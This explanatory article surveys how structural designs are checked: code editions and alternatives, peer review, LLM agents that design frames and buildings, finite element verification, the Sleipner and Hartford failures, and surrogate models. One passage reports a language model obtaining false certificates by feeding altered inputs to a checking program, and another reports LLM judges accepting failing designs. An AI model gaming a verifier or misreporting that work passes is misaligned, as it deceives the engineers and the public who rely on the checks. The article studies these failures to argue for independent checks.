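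Europe is about to have the same problem on a larger scale, because for a while the right edition of the Eurocodes will depend on the country, the date and sometimes the contract. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026) belongs to the second generation. In the UK, the first generation applies until 30 March 2028 unless the authority or the project specification requires otherwise. BSI lets engineers combine the two with care, provided the result is at least as reliable as the first generation requires. NSAI, Ireland's standards body, plans to adopt the whole new set by the end of March 2027 and allow both for a year. Norway will switch all at once at the beginning of 2028, according to Standard Norway's *Next generation Eurocodes (second-generation)*.

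A program that misses an exception in the code can make a building stronger than necessary or too weak. Under section 1605.1 of the IBC, engineers who use the allowable stress combinations need not add flat-roof snow loads of 45 pounds per square foot or less to earthquake loads. A program that misses this exception will make the building somewhat stronger than necessary. Another exception forbids a third, older set of load combinations where tornado loads govern the design, and a program that misses it could leave the building too weak.

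A missing clause is the hardest of these errors to notice, because the program reports only on the rules it contains. The steel beam with bracing only at its ends had a ratio of 2.8, but a checker without the clause on sideways buckling would report 0.70. A report of "no violations" is therefore of little use without a list of the clauses the program checked and, preferably, those it did not.

### Forms that the code does not describe

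Much of a building code concerns familiar parts. The usual formulas for steel beams, for example, cover I-shapes, tubes and other standard sections, but not a branching bracket from a topology optimizer. BSI's 2002 Eurocode does not specifically cover unusual forms of construction, and it requires designers who use them to seek additional expert consideration.

An unusual form can comply with the IBC without special approval. The code requires a rational analysis, which an engineer can do by analysing the shape with finite elements and comparing the stresses with the limits for the material. If no accepted limit exists, for instance for the fatigue of a printed joint, or if the design departs from a specific rule, the engineer needs the building official's approval for an alternative.

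Section 104.2.3 of the 2024 IBC sets out the procedure for approving an alternative to what the code prescribes. *2024 IBC Update*, a Shums Coda Associates training course for officials, goes through it clause by clause. The applicant must submit a written request if the official requires one. The alternative must comply with the intent of the code and be at least equivalent to what the code prescribes in quality, strength, effectiveness, durability, fire safety and other safety, as applicable. If the applicant relies on tests, they must be large enough in scale to predict how the finished construction will perform, and they must be done by someone the official accepts. An official who refuses the request must give reasons in writing.

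The official may also require a peer review by someone the official has approved. A proposal in the International Code Council's *BCAC Group B PC report* (2022) defined peer review as an independent and objective technical review by an approved third party. Peer review is probably the most useful safeguard for a generated design, as long as the reviewer builds a separate analysis model. A reviewer who only reads the designer's model can easily accept its assumptions along with its results.

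Chicago's version of IBC section 1709, *Preconstruction load tests* (American Legal Publishing), requires a load test before construction when engineers cannot design the proposed construction using accepted engineering practice, or when the design method does not comply with the standard for the material. An approved agency carries out the tests and certifies the results.

Performance-based design is a broader alternative in which the engineer shows that the building will achieve a stated result, such as a low enough probability of collapse, without having to follow every prescriptive rule. The International Code Council publishes a separate Performance Code for such designs, and the 2024 IBC adds an exception for designs that comply with it. But the exception excludes structural materials and structural designs, so it does not cover a generated frame. Washington does not adopt the Performance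 Code, according to a proposal in the Washington State Building Code Council's *Alternative Materials, Design, and Methods of Construction and Equipment* (2024). The California Division of the State Architect, which reviews public school buildings, does not permit the exception. It requires alternative systems to satisfy section 1.3 of ASCE 7, which lets engineers demonstrate adequate reliability by analysis, with tests where necessary.

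The Eurocodes reach a similar result in a different way. The 2002 edition separates principles, which generally permit no alternative, from application rules, which are accepted ways to satisfy them. Designers may replace an application rule if they show that their own rule accords with the principles and provides at least equivalent safety, serviceability and durability. They then can't describe the design as wholly in accordance with EN 1990, and some products may lose eligibility for the CE mark that European law requires. The 2026 edition uses verbs instead, with "shall" allowing no deviation and "should" allowing alternatives that are technically justified, subject to national rules and the contract.

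Both editions also have an annex on design assisted by testing, which explains how to turn a few test results into a strength that a designer may use. Suppose three copies of a generated bracket fail at an average of 300 kN, with a standard deviation of 15 kN. The designer wants the load that 95 percent of such brackets would withstand. Under the annex's method for an unknown spread, the designer subtracts 3.37 standard deviations from the average and gets 249 kN. With ten tests and the same average and spread, the multiplier is 1.92 and the result is 271 kN. A safety factor for the material reduces either figure further. The larger deduction for small samples is awkward for generative design, because the method assumes that the test pieces represent the parts in the building, and generative design can produce a different bracket for every joint.

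Even for ordinary forms, the 2002 edition of the Eurocodes treats a design that follows its rules as meeting the requirements only if appropriately qualified and experienced people chose the structural system and designed the structure. The 2026 edition also assumes qualified designers. So if software produces a frame and no engineer examines the software's choices, the frame could pass every numerical check and still not be treated as meeting the requirements.

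### What a building authority reviews

The authority's plan review can catch some of these errors. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Professional Engineering Guidance Document* (2026) answers a county building official's questions about how far a reviewer may go. Reviewers in Idaho need not be licensed engineers. They may demand supporting calculations even if the engineer says the design rests on "best judgment". They may comment on anything in the documents and redo the arithmetic, but an unlicensed reviewer may not practise engineering. The board suggests that an office without the expertise for a proper review get help from someone who has it.

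To catch the error in the 8-metre beam, a reviewer would have to notice that the calculation left out the safety factors, because redoing the arithmetic would not reveal it. The Idaho official described almost the same problem, writing that it was "very common" for the cover page to list the correct design criteria while the calculations used other factors. The official admitted that the office was not qualified to review the calculations fully, but still wanted to see them to check the criteria. A generated report could easily have the same fault, since a language model can write a correct cover page without passing the factors to the analysis program.

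Under the IBC, officials can also require a technical report from a qualified engineer or laboratory at the applicant's expense, and they can order tests if the evidence of compliance is insufficient. They may interpret the code but may not waive its specific requirements. A plan review can't establish whether the contractor will build what the drawings show, so later inspections check the construction.

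The US Department of Energy provides official software, COMcheck, that automatically checks commercial and high-rise residential projects against one part of the code, the energy standards. The user enters the building's details, and the program reports which parts of the walls, lighting or heating and cooling fail to comply. In *Automatic Building Code Review* (2025), Wan, Xu and colleagues at a national laboratory connected COMcheck to a language model. When asked how much lighting power a 500-square-metre bank may have, the model identified the building type, size and code edition and passed them to COMcheck, which returned 3,019 watts. Wan and colleagues found this approach more rigorous than having a language model look up the clauses and reason about them.

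The model can still supply the wrong inputs. One threshold in the energy standard is 25,000 square feet (about 2,323 square metres) in the American edition but 2,300 square metres in the metric edition. A building of 2,310 square metres is therefore above the threshold in the metric edition and below it in the American one. The model simply converts the units, so it can put such a building on the wrong side of the threshold.

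COMcheck checks energy rules but does not cover structure. Energy rules suit an official program because many of them require only comparison with a number in a table, while a structural reviewer also has to check whether the analysis describes the real building.

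## Language models that design buildings, and who decides that a design passes

In the energy-code experiment, the language model chose the inputs and COMcheck calculated the answer. Newer agents that design whole structures divide the work similarly. A language model proposes the beams, columns and walls, and an analysis program calculates how they perform. A program, a person or the language model itself must also decide when the design is good enough to stop, and how far anyone can trust the result depends partly on which of them decides.

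### The agent loop

Most of these agents follow the same five steps. The language model reads the brief and picks out the dimensions, loads and materials. It then writes an analysis model, which lists the joints, members, cross-sections, supports and loads. A structural calculation program, called a solver, computes the forces and movements. The agent compares the results with the limits. If the design exceeds any limit, the agent revises it and runs the solver again.

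For example, the solver returns a demand of 288 kNm for the 8-metre beam from the discussion of load combinations. This is more than the beam's capacity, so the language model might choose a deeper section with a capacity of 320 kNm. The deeper section is slightly heavier, so the agent has to repeat the analysis before it can accept the new demand-to-capacity ratio of about 0.9.

### Getting the analysis model right

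The second step is hard because a building frame has hundreds of parts that must connect correctly. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* describes a group of agents that write models for SAP2000, a commercial analysis program. The brief gives the grid lines of the floor plan and the number of storeys in each cell of the grid. One agent divides the building into floors, and others place the joints, beams, slabs and columns. Between steps, the system checks for duplicate joints and for members that end at nonexistent joints.

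The system analysed each of ten irregular frames ten times. In 90 percent of the runs, its results were within 1 percent of those from a model built by hand. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to write the whole SAP2000 file in one attempt, never produced a correct model, and only 4 percent of GPT-5.4's files loaded. When the system's specialized agents failed, they had usually given members the wrong cross-section, left out loads or added loads that were not in the brief. A missing load is the most dangerous of these mistakes because it makes the structure look safer than it is. The system only analyses frames, so an engineer still has to choose the member sizes.

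A larger test found the same difficulty with other models. Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *StructureClaw*, gave nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 50 standard tasks on beams, trusses and frames. With only general instructions, the agents produced a structural model in 87.0 percent of runs, but that model matched the reference structure in only 25.0 percent. They completed the whole task, from request to report, correctly in 22.0 percent. Specialized instructions and validation steps raised this to 82.9 percent, and all nine language models improved. Qin and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results don't show which change helped most.

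A simulation can run to a solution even when it solves the wrong problem. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) gives five examples and proposes a program that reads the simulation file and compares its physics with a specification of the request. The program marks anything it can't reconstruct as unresolved. This helped some language models repair their files but made others worse at it. When a language model had misread the request, the program compared the file with that misreading, and the language model then changed correct code to match.

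Some systems still leave part of the calculation to the language model. *Enhancing reliability and automation of LLM-based structural analysis* (Heo, 2026) describes a system in which language models solved a frame-collapse problem entirely by verifying and correcting their own work. But for an eight-storey steel frame, preset rules sent the hardest calculations to MATLAB, a numerical program.

### Repairing members until a checker accepts them

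Agents also design individual members. In Chen and Bao's system for reinforced concrete beams and columns, agents extract the dimensions, analyse the member, choose the reinforcement and cross-check one another's work. Luo, Lin and colleagues argue in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) that such systems lack an automatic way to turn a failed check into a repair. Their system has three layers of verification, and the third produces instructions for the next attempt.

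The first layer tests the solver on ten standard problems. Its results must be within 1 percent of the textbook formula or, where there is no simple formula, within 2 to 3 percent of a separate model in another program, ANSYS. The second layer checks that each analysis model has joints, supports and loads before the solver runs. It also shows the user a drawing to approve, which can catch mistakes such as confusing the span with the total length. The third layer compares the results with the limits in Chinese codes for sag, stress and the slenderness of truss members in compression.

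If a design fails, the third layer lists each violation with the actual value, the limit and the size of the excess. The next prompt includes this list and an instruction for the repair. If a beam sags 21 percent too much, for example, the instruction is to deepen the section or use a stronger grade of material. The loop allows up to ten rounds. Once the design complies, a second stage tries three variations to improve a score for safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability.

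Luo and colleagues ran the system ten times on each of 44 cases, with and without the repair stages.

| Structure | Cases | Comply without repair | Comply with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam on two supports | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever beam | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beam (several spans) | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |
| All | 44 | 56.8% | 98.6% |

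A single prompt to the language model and a single agent with all the tools each also scored 56.8 percent, so extra agents and tools did not help without the repair loop. The repaired designs used about 6 percent less material on average, because many of the originals were much larger than necessary. Replacing the language model, DeepSeek V4, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no detectable difference, but the comparison covered only five cases.

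The 98.6 percent figure shows that the loop can satisfy its own checker, since the same program guides the repairs and measures compliance. The solver tests are good evidence that the calculations are right, but not that the list of code limits is complete. The cases were also simple, covering only flat structures that do not crack or bend permanently under load.

All six failed runs involved frames. The loop can resize members but can't change a frame's layout, which was the problem in these cases. After ten rounds, the system marked each design as failed, listed the remaining violations and left the decision to the engineer.

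### The Vibe Building experiment

Jiang and colleagues worked with whole buildings and let the language model change the layout too. The name Vibe Building comes from vibe coding, in which a programmer describes a program in ordinary language and accepts whatever code runs. Their collection has 3,577 buildings under six families of design codes (Chinese, European, American, Japanese, Indian and New Zealand): 832 synthetic buildings, 2,010 reconstructed from published descriptions, 658 based on real buildings and 77 towers with complex shapes. The brief may be text, a sketch with text, or photographs.

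The solver gives each design a margin for each rule:

margin = s × (limit − demand) / |limit|

The margin for each rule is s × (limit − demand) / limit, where s is +1 if the rule sets a maximum and −1 if it sets a minimum. If a storey may move sideways by at most 0.0020 of its height and the solver calculates 0.0017, the margin is 0.0003 / 0.0020, or +0.15. If another rule requires the earthquake force in the design to be at least 0.016 of the building's weight and it is only 0.012, the margin is −(0.016 − 0.012) / 0.016, or −0.25. A design passes only if its smallest margin is zero or more, so this one fails. For a rule that sets a maximum, the margin is 1 minus the utilization ratio.

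Jiang and colleagues call their procedure PE-Loop, for "physics engine in the loop". It works as follows:

1. The language model reads the brief and decides whether the building should start with a concrete core or shear walls.
2. An ordinary search program sets the column size. It has 45 options, from 0.30 to 2.50 metres in steps of 50 millimetres, and tries the largest first. If that passes, the program repeatedly halves the range to find the smallest column that also passes. This takes at most nine solver runs, including final checks.
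3. If even the largest column fails, the language model sees which rules the design broke and picks one change. It can add a core or a wall, reshape the core, adjust the beams or the concrete grade, or switch to a different system for resisting sideways forces.
4. The search for a column size starts again. After three such changes or 15 solver runs, the procedure reports that it has found no acceptable design.

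The halving search assumes that a larger column never reduces the worst margin. If that is false for some building, the search may miss the smallest column that works, but the solver still checks the final design before accepting it.

Accepted designs then go through further checks outside the loop. The software selects one earthquake record from a set of 44, scales it to the site and simulates the building's response. It does the same with three ten-minute wind records. The last check, which the paper calls the constructability gate, is a rule on beam proportions.

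The main experiment covered 130 buildings that need a core or a wall because resizing their columns and beams is not enough. The table shows the results for four language models as shares of 390 answers (three per building). A design that failed the code checks in the loop also counts as a failure in the later columns.

| Language model | Code checks in the loop | Earthquake record | Wind records | Beam rule | All four |
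|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.3% | 60.8% | 70.0% | 46.4% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 77.4% | 58.2% | 68.7% | 34.9% | 23.6% |
| GLM 5.2 Fast | 76.9% | 59.2% | 66.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.1% | 61.5% | 71.0% | 43.3% | 28.2% |

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave the same task to four general-purpose agents, including Codex and Claude Code. These agents could also run the solver up to 15 times, but each agent decided when to stop and what to submit. Their results depended heavily on the language model. With Codex, 83.3 percent of answers passed the code checks when it used GLM 5.2 Fast, and 14.1 percent passed when it used Qwen3.8-Flash.

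Jiang and colleagues attribute PE-Loop's steadier results to having the solver decide whether a design passes. The results may also be steadier partly because an ordinary program chooses the column sizes, which leaves the language model less to do. On a separate set of 59 easier buildings, a search with no language model found acceptable designs as often as PE-Loop did, for 98.3 percent of the buildings. The language model still helped there, since PE-Loop used only about 56 percent of its allowed solver runs while the plain search used nearly all of them, and PE-Loop's designs passed the wind records much more often. However, PE-Loop's designs contained 5.7 percent more concrete than those from an exhaustive search.

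### Why so many designs broke the beam rule

The beam rule comes from the Chinese seismic code, which says that a beam's clear span, the distance between the faces of its columns, must be at least four times its depth. Short, deep beams tend to crack suddenly in an earthquake, whereas longer ones bend first and absorb energy.

For the 59 easier buildings, 42.75 percent of the Codex designs that passed the code checks broke this rule. The share was between 44 and 51 percent for the other general-purpose agents and highest for PE-Loop, at 72.41 percent. None of the systems checked the rule while designing. Jiang and colleagues call these designs unbuildable. A contractor could probably cast most of the beams, but the code does not allow them.

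PE-Loop did worst because it enlarges the columns before it tries a new core or wall. In its standard frame, the beam depth is 0.8 times the column width, so a thicker column makes the beam deeper and shortens the clear span. If the columns are 6 metres apart, centre to centre, and 1.40 metres wide, the beam is 1.12 metres deep and spans 4.60 metres, a span-to-depth ratio of 4.1. With columns 1.45 metres wide, the beam is 1.16 metres deep and spans 4.55 metres, so the ratio falls to 3.9 and the beam breaks the rule.

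Making the beams shallower would have fixed 123 of PE-Loop's 126 violations, so Jiang and colleagues built the rule into the loop and repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The share of answers that passed the solver's code checks fell from 91.3 to 61.5 percent, because many of the earlier designs had relied on very thick columns. The first version's high pass rate therefore came partly from designs that the code forbids. The share of answers that passed every check rose from 35.6 to 45.4 percent, and the designs used about 10 percent less concrete.

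The exact violation rates are uncertain because the researchers estimated most buildings' floor plans from their floor areas, assuming fixed proportions. This assumption affects the distance between columns and therefore the ratio. Checking other detailing rules could also reveal more violations.

### Replacing the solver with a language-model judge

Jiang and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by running PE-Loop on 60 buildings with three different judges and keeping everything else the same. DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed the designs each time. The judge was the solver in one version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself in another, and the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the third. Each version gave 180 answers, and the researchers then checked every submitted design with the solver.

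| Judge | Designs it accepted | Designs that really passed | Share of acceptances that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 140 (77.78%) | 140 (77.78%) | 0% |
| Same language model | 89 (49.44%) | 37 (20.56%) | 58.43% |
| Stronger language model | 72 (40.00%) | 31 (17.22%) | 56.94% |

The language-model judges also harmed the design process. When the same model acted as judge, 44 percent of the evaluations went to misdirected repairs, and a typical run took more than twice as long. The solver's perfect score is less informative, since the same program made the decision and then checked it. The more useful finding is that the loop produced few good designs without the solver's feedback.

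An experiment in other fields had a similar result. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 achievable design goals in subjects such as drone aerodynamics and electrical filters. The model produced valid designs for 26 of the goals without a physics program, and for 44 when a program checked each proposal and reported what was wrong.

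### How far the result can be trusted

The main weakness of the experiment is that the language-model judges received only the brief, the code limits and the design's dimensions, not the solver's output. An experienced engineer would also struggle to tell from the column sizes alone whether a 30-storey building sways too much. The experiment shows that a language model cannot replace the calculation, but Jiang and colleagues did not test how well one would judge a design if given the solver's results.

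The general-purpose agents are the nearest substitute, since they could read the solver's results before submitting an answer. With GLM 5.2 Fast, 86.9 percent of Claude Code's answers passed the code checks, 10 percentage points more than PE-Loop's. With Qwen3.8-Flash, Claude Code was 21 points behind PE-Loop. A language model that can read the solver's results can therefore do well, but less dependably than PE-Loop.

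Research on material formulas suggests that a language-model reviewer can help but isn't reliable enough to have the final say. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrote formulas for how rubber and soft tissue deform, and another checked them against nine physical requirements. These checks raised the share of formulas that passed a separate numerical test from 90 to 95 percent with Claude Opus 4.7, and from 47 to 60 percent with Kimi K2.5. The stronger model did much better here, unlike in the building experiment.

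The 60 buildings in the judge experiment were also unusually hard, accounting for 33 of the 34 failures in PE-Loop's main run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Jiang and colleagues sorted 3,216 buildings by difficulty. Of these, 1,836 needed only a change in member sizes, and every system passed at least 93 percent of a sample of them. A language-model judge would probably wrongly accept fewer designs for such buildings, because more of the designs would be sound.

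The models in the experiment were not the strongest available either, so the exact percentages may not apply to the best current ones. But even the best current models fall short on externally graded engineering tasks. In *PLE*, Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 85 realistic assignments in structural, civil, electrical and mechanical engineering, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 50.6 percent. The score gives partial credit, so it does not mean that half of the designs were acceptable. In about half of the tasks, a language model grades the agent's files against specific criteria that experts wrote, such as the correct total in a cost estimate, which is much easier than judging whether a frame is stiff enough.

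*PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on designing optical devices. A separate simulator that the agents could not alter determined whether their designs passed. GPT-6 Astra produced a valid design for all 16 open-ended tasks, but only two came within 5 percent of every performance target, even though the agent could test its drafts in the simulator as it worked.

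Solver checks also have limits. In PE-Loop, they typically cover how the whole building moves, including the sway of each storey, twisting and overall stiffness. The software does not report the forces in individual members, so the loop cannot apply the building code's limit on column compression. The loop takes the worst result from the gravity, wind and earthquake cases without applying the code's load-combination factors. Jiang and colleagues describe this as conservative, which may be reasonable for sway, but it could easily be unsafe for member strength, as the 8-metre beam showed.

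The earthquake and wind checks are not fully independent, because they use the same simplified model of the building as the loop. If that model is wrong, both checks may miss the error. The model assumes the building is not permanently damaged. The earthquake check applies only one earthquake record, in one direction, while seismic codes that call for this type of analysis usually require at least three records.

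When the brief was a sketch or a photograph, the language model had to estimate the building's shape, but the solver tested the design on the true shape from the collection. On a real project, the solver would probably have only the shape and loads that the language model had read from the brief. Vyas and Stoev showed how this can go wrong, using an astrophysics problem that fixed the masses of two stars and asked for an impossible result. When the checking program accepted the masses from the language model, the model obtained a false certificate in 10 of 15 trials by submitting different masses. When the program took the masses from the original problem and calculated the result itself, it issued no false certificates in 80 trials across all five subjects.

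For a building, the spans, loads and site data should go from the brief to the solver by a route the language model can't change, or a person should compare them with the brief before the analysis. Even with the beam rule built in, fewer than half of PE-Loop's designs passed every check. Jiang and colleagues describe all the designs as schematic and say no licensed engineer has reviewed them.

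## Checking by simulation and physical test

The agents that designed whole buildings relied on a solver, which can give a wrong answer for two reasons. The program may solve its equations inaccurately, or the equations may not describe the real structure. Verification checks for the first error, and validation checks for the second by comparing the result with reality. If a program correctly calculates the bending in a beam that rests freely on two supports, the result passes verification. But if the builder welds the ends of the beam to stiff columns, the result fails validation because the real beam bends differently.

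### Checking a finite element model

Engineers can start with hand calculations. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from NAFEMS, an association of simulation engineers, uses a wall from an offshore platform that sank in 1991. It simplifies the wall to a 5-metre span between two corners, under an even water pressure set at 1 newton per square metre to keep the numbers simple. A strip of wall 1 metre high then carries 5 newtons. By symmetry, the shear force at each end, which tends to slide the wall past its support, is exactly 2.5 newtons, however stiff the corners are. The bending moment at the ends does depend on the corners. It is 2.08 newton-metres if they cannot rotate, and about an eighth less in a fine-mesh finite element model with realistic corners.

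The next check is equilibrium, which requires the forces at the supports to add up to the total load, here 5 newtons. A solver's support forces will normally balance whatever loads are in its input file, so the engineer should work out the total from the brief. The check can then also reveal a missing load, one of the mistakes that agents made when they wrote models for SAP2000.

The engineer then needs to know whether the elements are small enough. Smaller elements usually give a more accurate result but take longer to compute, so the engineer repeats the analysis on finer meshes and looks at how the result changes. Suppose the peak stress in a bracket comes out like this:

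| Element size | Calculated peak stress (MPa) | Change from the previous mesh | Shortfall against the estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm | 160 | | 17% |
| 4 mm | 184 | +24 | 4% |
| 2 mm | 190 | +6 | 1% |
| Estimated limit | 192 | | |

Halving the element size raises the computed stress in the bracket by 24 MPa the first time and 6 MPa the second time, a quarter as much. If each further halving adds a quarter of the previous change, the remaining increases are about 1.5, 0.4, 0.1 MPa and so on, for a total of 2 MPa. In general, the limit can be estimated by adding the last change divided by (R − 1) to the finest result, where R is the ratio of each change to the next, here 4. If the permitted stress is 170 MPa, the utilization ratio is 0.94 on the coarsest mesh and 1.13 at the estimated limit, so a bracket that should fail the check would pass it on the coarsest mesh.

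The estimate works only once the changes shrink steadily. In NAFEMS's exercise, one error grew when the mesh went from two elements per edge to four, and fell only after that. At a perfectly sharp inside corner, the calculated stress keeps rising as the elements shrink, so it has no limit to estimate. The engineer has to model the corner's real radius or check the total force across the section.

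The same analysis can also give different answers depending on how the forces are calculated from its results. The forces at the nodes, the points where elements meet, balance the loads on any mesh. In the exercise, they gave the exact shear at the end of the wall even on the coarsest mesh. Engineers often add up the stresses across a section instead, which needs a much finer mesh to be accurate. At one section, this method gave a third of the true bending with two elements per edge, and the error fell below 5 percent only with 32.

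Running the same input file through a second solver can expose a fault in the first program but not a wrong assumption in the file. Finding a wrong assumption takes a second engineer who builds a separate model, as in peer review, and this costs more.

Supports and connections need a separate check because real joints are rarely as simple as modelled ones. If the ends of the 8-metre beam can rotate freely, its factored load of 36 kN per metre causes bending of 288 kNm at the middle and zero at the ends. If the ends cannot rotate, the bending is 96 kNm at the middle and 192 kNm at the ends. A beam with a capacity of 240 kNm would therefore pass if the ends were modelled as rigid but fail if they were modelled as free. A real joint falls somewhere between, so the engineer can run both cases and design each part for the worse one.

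### Sleipner A

Norwegian Contractors built the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform for Norway's state oil company, Statoil. The base was 110 metres high and consisted of 24 hollow cells with small triangular shafts, called tricells, between them. On 23 August 1991, a crew was lowering it into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck when a tricell wall failed. The base sank within 18 minutes. Nobody was hurt, but the total loss was about $700 million (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000, *Failure of an Offshore Platform*). The tricells were open at the top and full of seawater, so their walls had to resist the full water pressure at that depth.

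The designers of the Sleipner structure wrongly assumed that their mesh was good enough to calculate the shear in its walls. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991), they divided the structure into 23,000 elements and calculated shear forces in the area that failed at only 53 percent of the correct values. When NAFEMS analysed a simplified wall with distorted elements like those in the original model, the shear was wrong by as much as 62 percent.

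The mesh became coarser after a design change that looked like an improvement. In Wackers's *Resonating Cultures* (2004), engineers from the project recall finding that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness. They filled in the sharp corners with concrete, which shortened the walls without adding much weight but also reduced the number of elements along each wall from six to four. Nobody expected this to affect the accuracy.

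The strength calculation was also wrong. The wall failed under about 65 metres of water, but it needed a strength of 105 metres to carry the planned 70 metres with a safety factor of 1.5. Collins and colleagues, hired by the project's structural engineering firm, used their own method and calculated that it would fail at 62 metres. The formulas in the Norwegian concrete code of 1977 gave 120 metres. The wall would have passed the code check even with the correct shear force, with a ratio of required to calculated strength of about 0.88. With the shear at 53 percent of its true value, the ratio would have been near 0.5, so the wall did not look critical.

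This complicates the usual lesson that a hand calculation would have prevented the accident. NAFEMS argues that one would have been sufficient, and the shear takes only one line of arithmetic. At 70 metres the pressure is about 700 kN per square metre, so on NAFEMS's simplified dimensions the shear is roughly 1,750 kN for each metre of the wall's height. Comparing that with the computer's figure would have exposed the bad mesh but not the optimistic strength formula, though a ratio of 0.88 would probably have made engineers examine the wall more closely.

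Several people could have made the comparison. Statoil's investigators concluded that the internal controls of Norwegian Contractors and a subcontractor should have revealed the errors, and that the engineers had relied on the computer analysis with few independent evaluations. The outside reviewer, Veritec, had warned about long, narrow elements. The design team reviewed the elements and proposed corrections in other parts of the structure, but judged the distortion in the tricells harmless because its angles, 13 and 26 degrees, were well within the 45 degrees that the team's handbook accepted, and an earlier platform had used similar elements.

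Wackers concludes from this that the judgments were reasonable at the time but turned out badly, and that there was no error for anyone to see. This is fair for the mesh, where each choice had a precedent, but less convincing for the missing calculation, because the engineers already knew the water pressure and the span. Knowing where to look was harder, because the engineers relied on software to choose which places to check by hand. It checked several thousand places for several hundred load cases and selected the critical ones. It never selected the ends of the tricell walls, because the calculated shear there was too low and the calculated strength too high. Engineers who check only the places a program selects can miss the places where the program is wrong.

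After the Sleipner platform sank, the research institute SINTEF repeated the analysis with other software and found that the original had underestimated the shear forces by about 43 percent. Full-scale tests of eight sections of the structure confirmed the cause, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). The engineers designed the replacement platform largely by hand, because correcting the software would have taken too long.

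### The Hartford Civic Center roof

The steel-frame roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut measured 91 by 110 metres and stood on four pylons. It collapsed under snow at 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, a few hours after about 5,000 people had watched a basketball game there. The designers had used an advanced computer program, which they had persuaded the city to buy by promising savings of half a million dollars, according to Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse*.

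The analysis treated the horizontal members in the top layer as braced at their midpoints, so that each could buckle only over a length of 4.57 metres. But the diagonal braces at the edges of the roof lay in a single sloping plane and did not stop the outer members from bowing out of that plane, which left those members effectively unbraced over their full 9.14 metres. Doubling the unbraced length of a slender member cuts its buckling load to a quarter.

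*Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) summarizes the report by Lev Zetlin Associates, the engineers whom the city's panel hired to investigate. The outer top members were overloaded by 852 percent on the east and west sides and by 213 percent on the north and south sides, and some inner ones by 72 percent. An overload of 852 percent means a load more than nine times the permitted load, so the missing bracing cannot explain all of the overload. The designers had also estimated the weight of the frame as 18 pounds per square foot when it was actually 23, and had used cross-shaped members that resist buckling poorly. The roof fell under a total load of 66 to 73 pounds per square foot, about half the 140 it should have been able to carry.

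The computer model contained only the main members and applied the roof loads only at the main joints. The investigators concluded that the designers would have found the instability if they had included the smaller members and the loads at the midpoints. The program could have solved its equations correctly without revealing the instability, so this was a failure of validation, whereas the mesh at Sleipner was a failure of verification.

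Other engineers disagreed about how the collapse began. Loomis, Loomis and colleagues calculated that the cross-shaped members most probably failed by twisting. A consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a weld at the scoreboard, an explanation that conflicts with all the other investigations. The Loomis firm agreed that gross design errors were responsible, so the dispute hardly affects the case for checking the model.

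The builders had carried out a crude validation test. They assembled the frame on the ground, where an inspection agency reported excessive movement, and then lifted it into place. Before they added the roof deck, it sagged twice as much as predicted. Later, the holes for the outer panels did not line up, and members of the public complained that the roof was visibly sagging. Each time, the designers replied that differences between theory and reality were to be expected. A difference of 5 or 10 percent would be normal, but an error of 100 percent under a load as simple as the frame's own weight meant that the model was wrong.

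The designers could have caught the mistake by checking the braces against the drawings of the real joints, or by rechecking the model when the sag was twice the predicted amount. An independent peer reviewer could also have caught it, but there was none. Hartford required such reviews for large private projects, and Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center* explains that the city did not review this one because it owned the building.

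### Trained models that stand in for the solver

A search for a good design may need thousands of analyses, and a full finite element run can take minutes or hours. Designers therefore often train a surrogate, a model that learns from a few hundred or thousand completed analyses to predict the result of a new one almost instantly. Besides checking that the solver matches reality, the engineer then also has to check that the surrogate matches the solver.

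A surrogate's average error is a poor guide to its error on the design that an optimizer selects. Suppose 1,000 candidate brackets all have a true peak stress of 200 MPa, and the surrogate's predictions scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 5 percent, or 10 MPa. The lowest prediction will typically be about 168 MPa, because the largest underestimate among 1,000 random errors is usually a little over three standard deviations. With a million candidates, it will be about 151 MPa. The true stress is still 200 MPa, so a more thorough search makes the selected prediction less accurate.

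Real errors are less random than this, since similar designs tend to have similar errors, which weakens the effect. But surrogates are usually least accurate at the edges of their training data, where the best designs often lie. *HFORD* (2026), which studies coils on chips that operate at very high frequencies, calls the result an "optimization illusion". The surrogate predicted that a design would meet its target almost exactly, but the full electromagnetic solver showed a large miss, even though the surrogate had been accurate on test examples held back from training. Some of the predicted curves had the right shape, with the peak shifted just enough to miss the target.

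*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026) measured the error for power modules, the stacked assemblies of metal, ceramic and silicon that switch large currents. The researchers searched for layer dimensions that would reduce the stress in the ceramic, among other goals. When they checked the selected designs with finite elements, the ones with the lowest predicted ceramic stress had the largest errors. In the first round, the predicted stress for these designs was too low by about a quarter.

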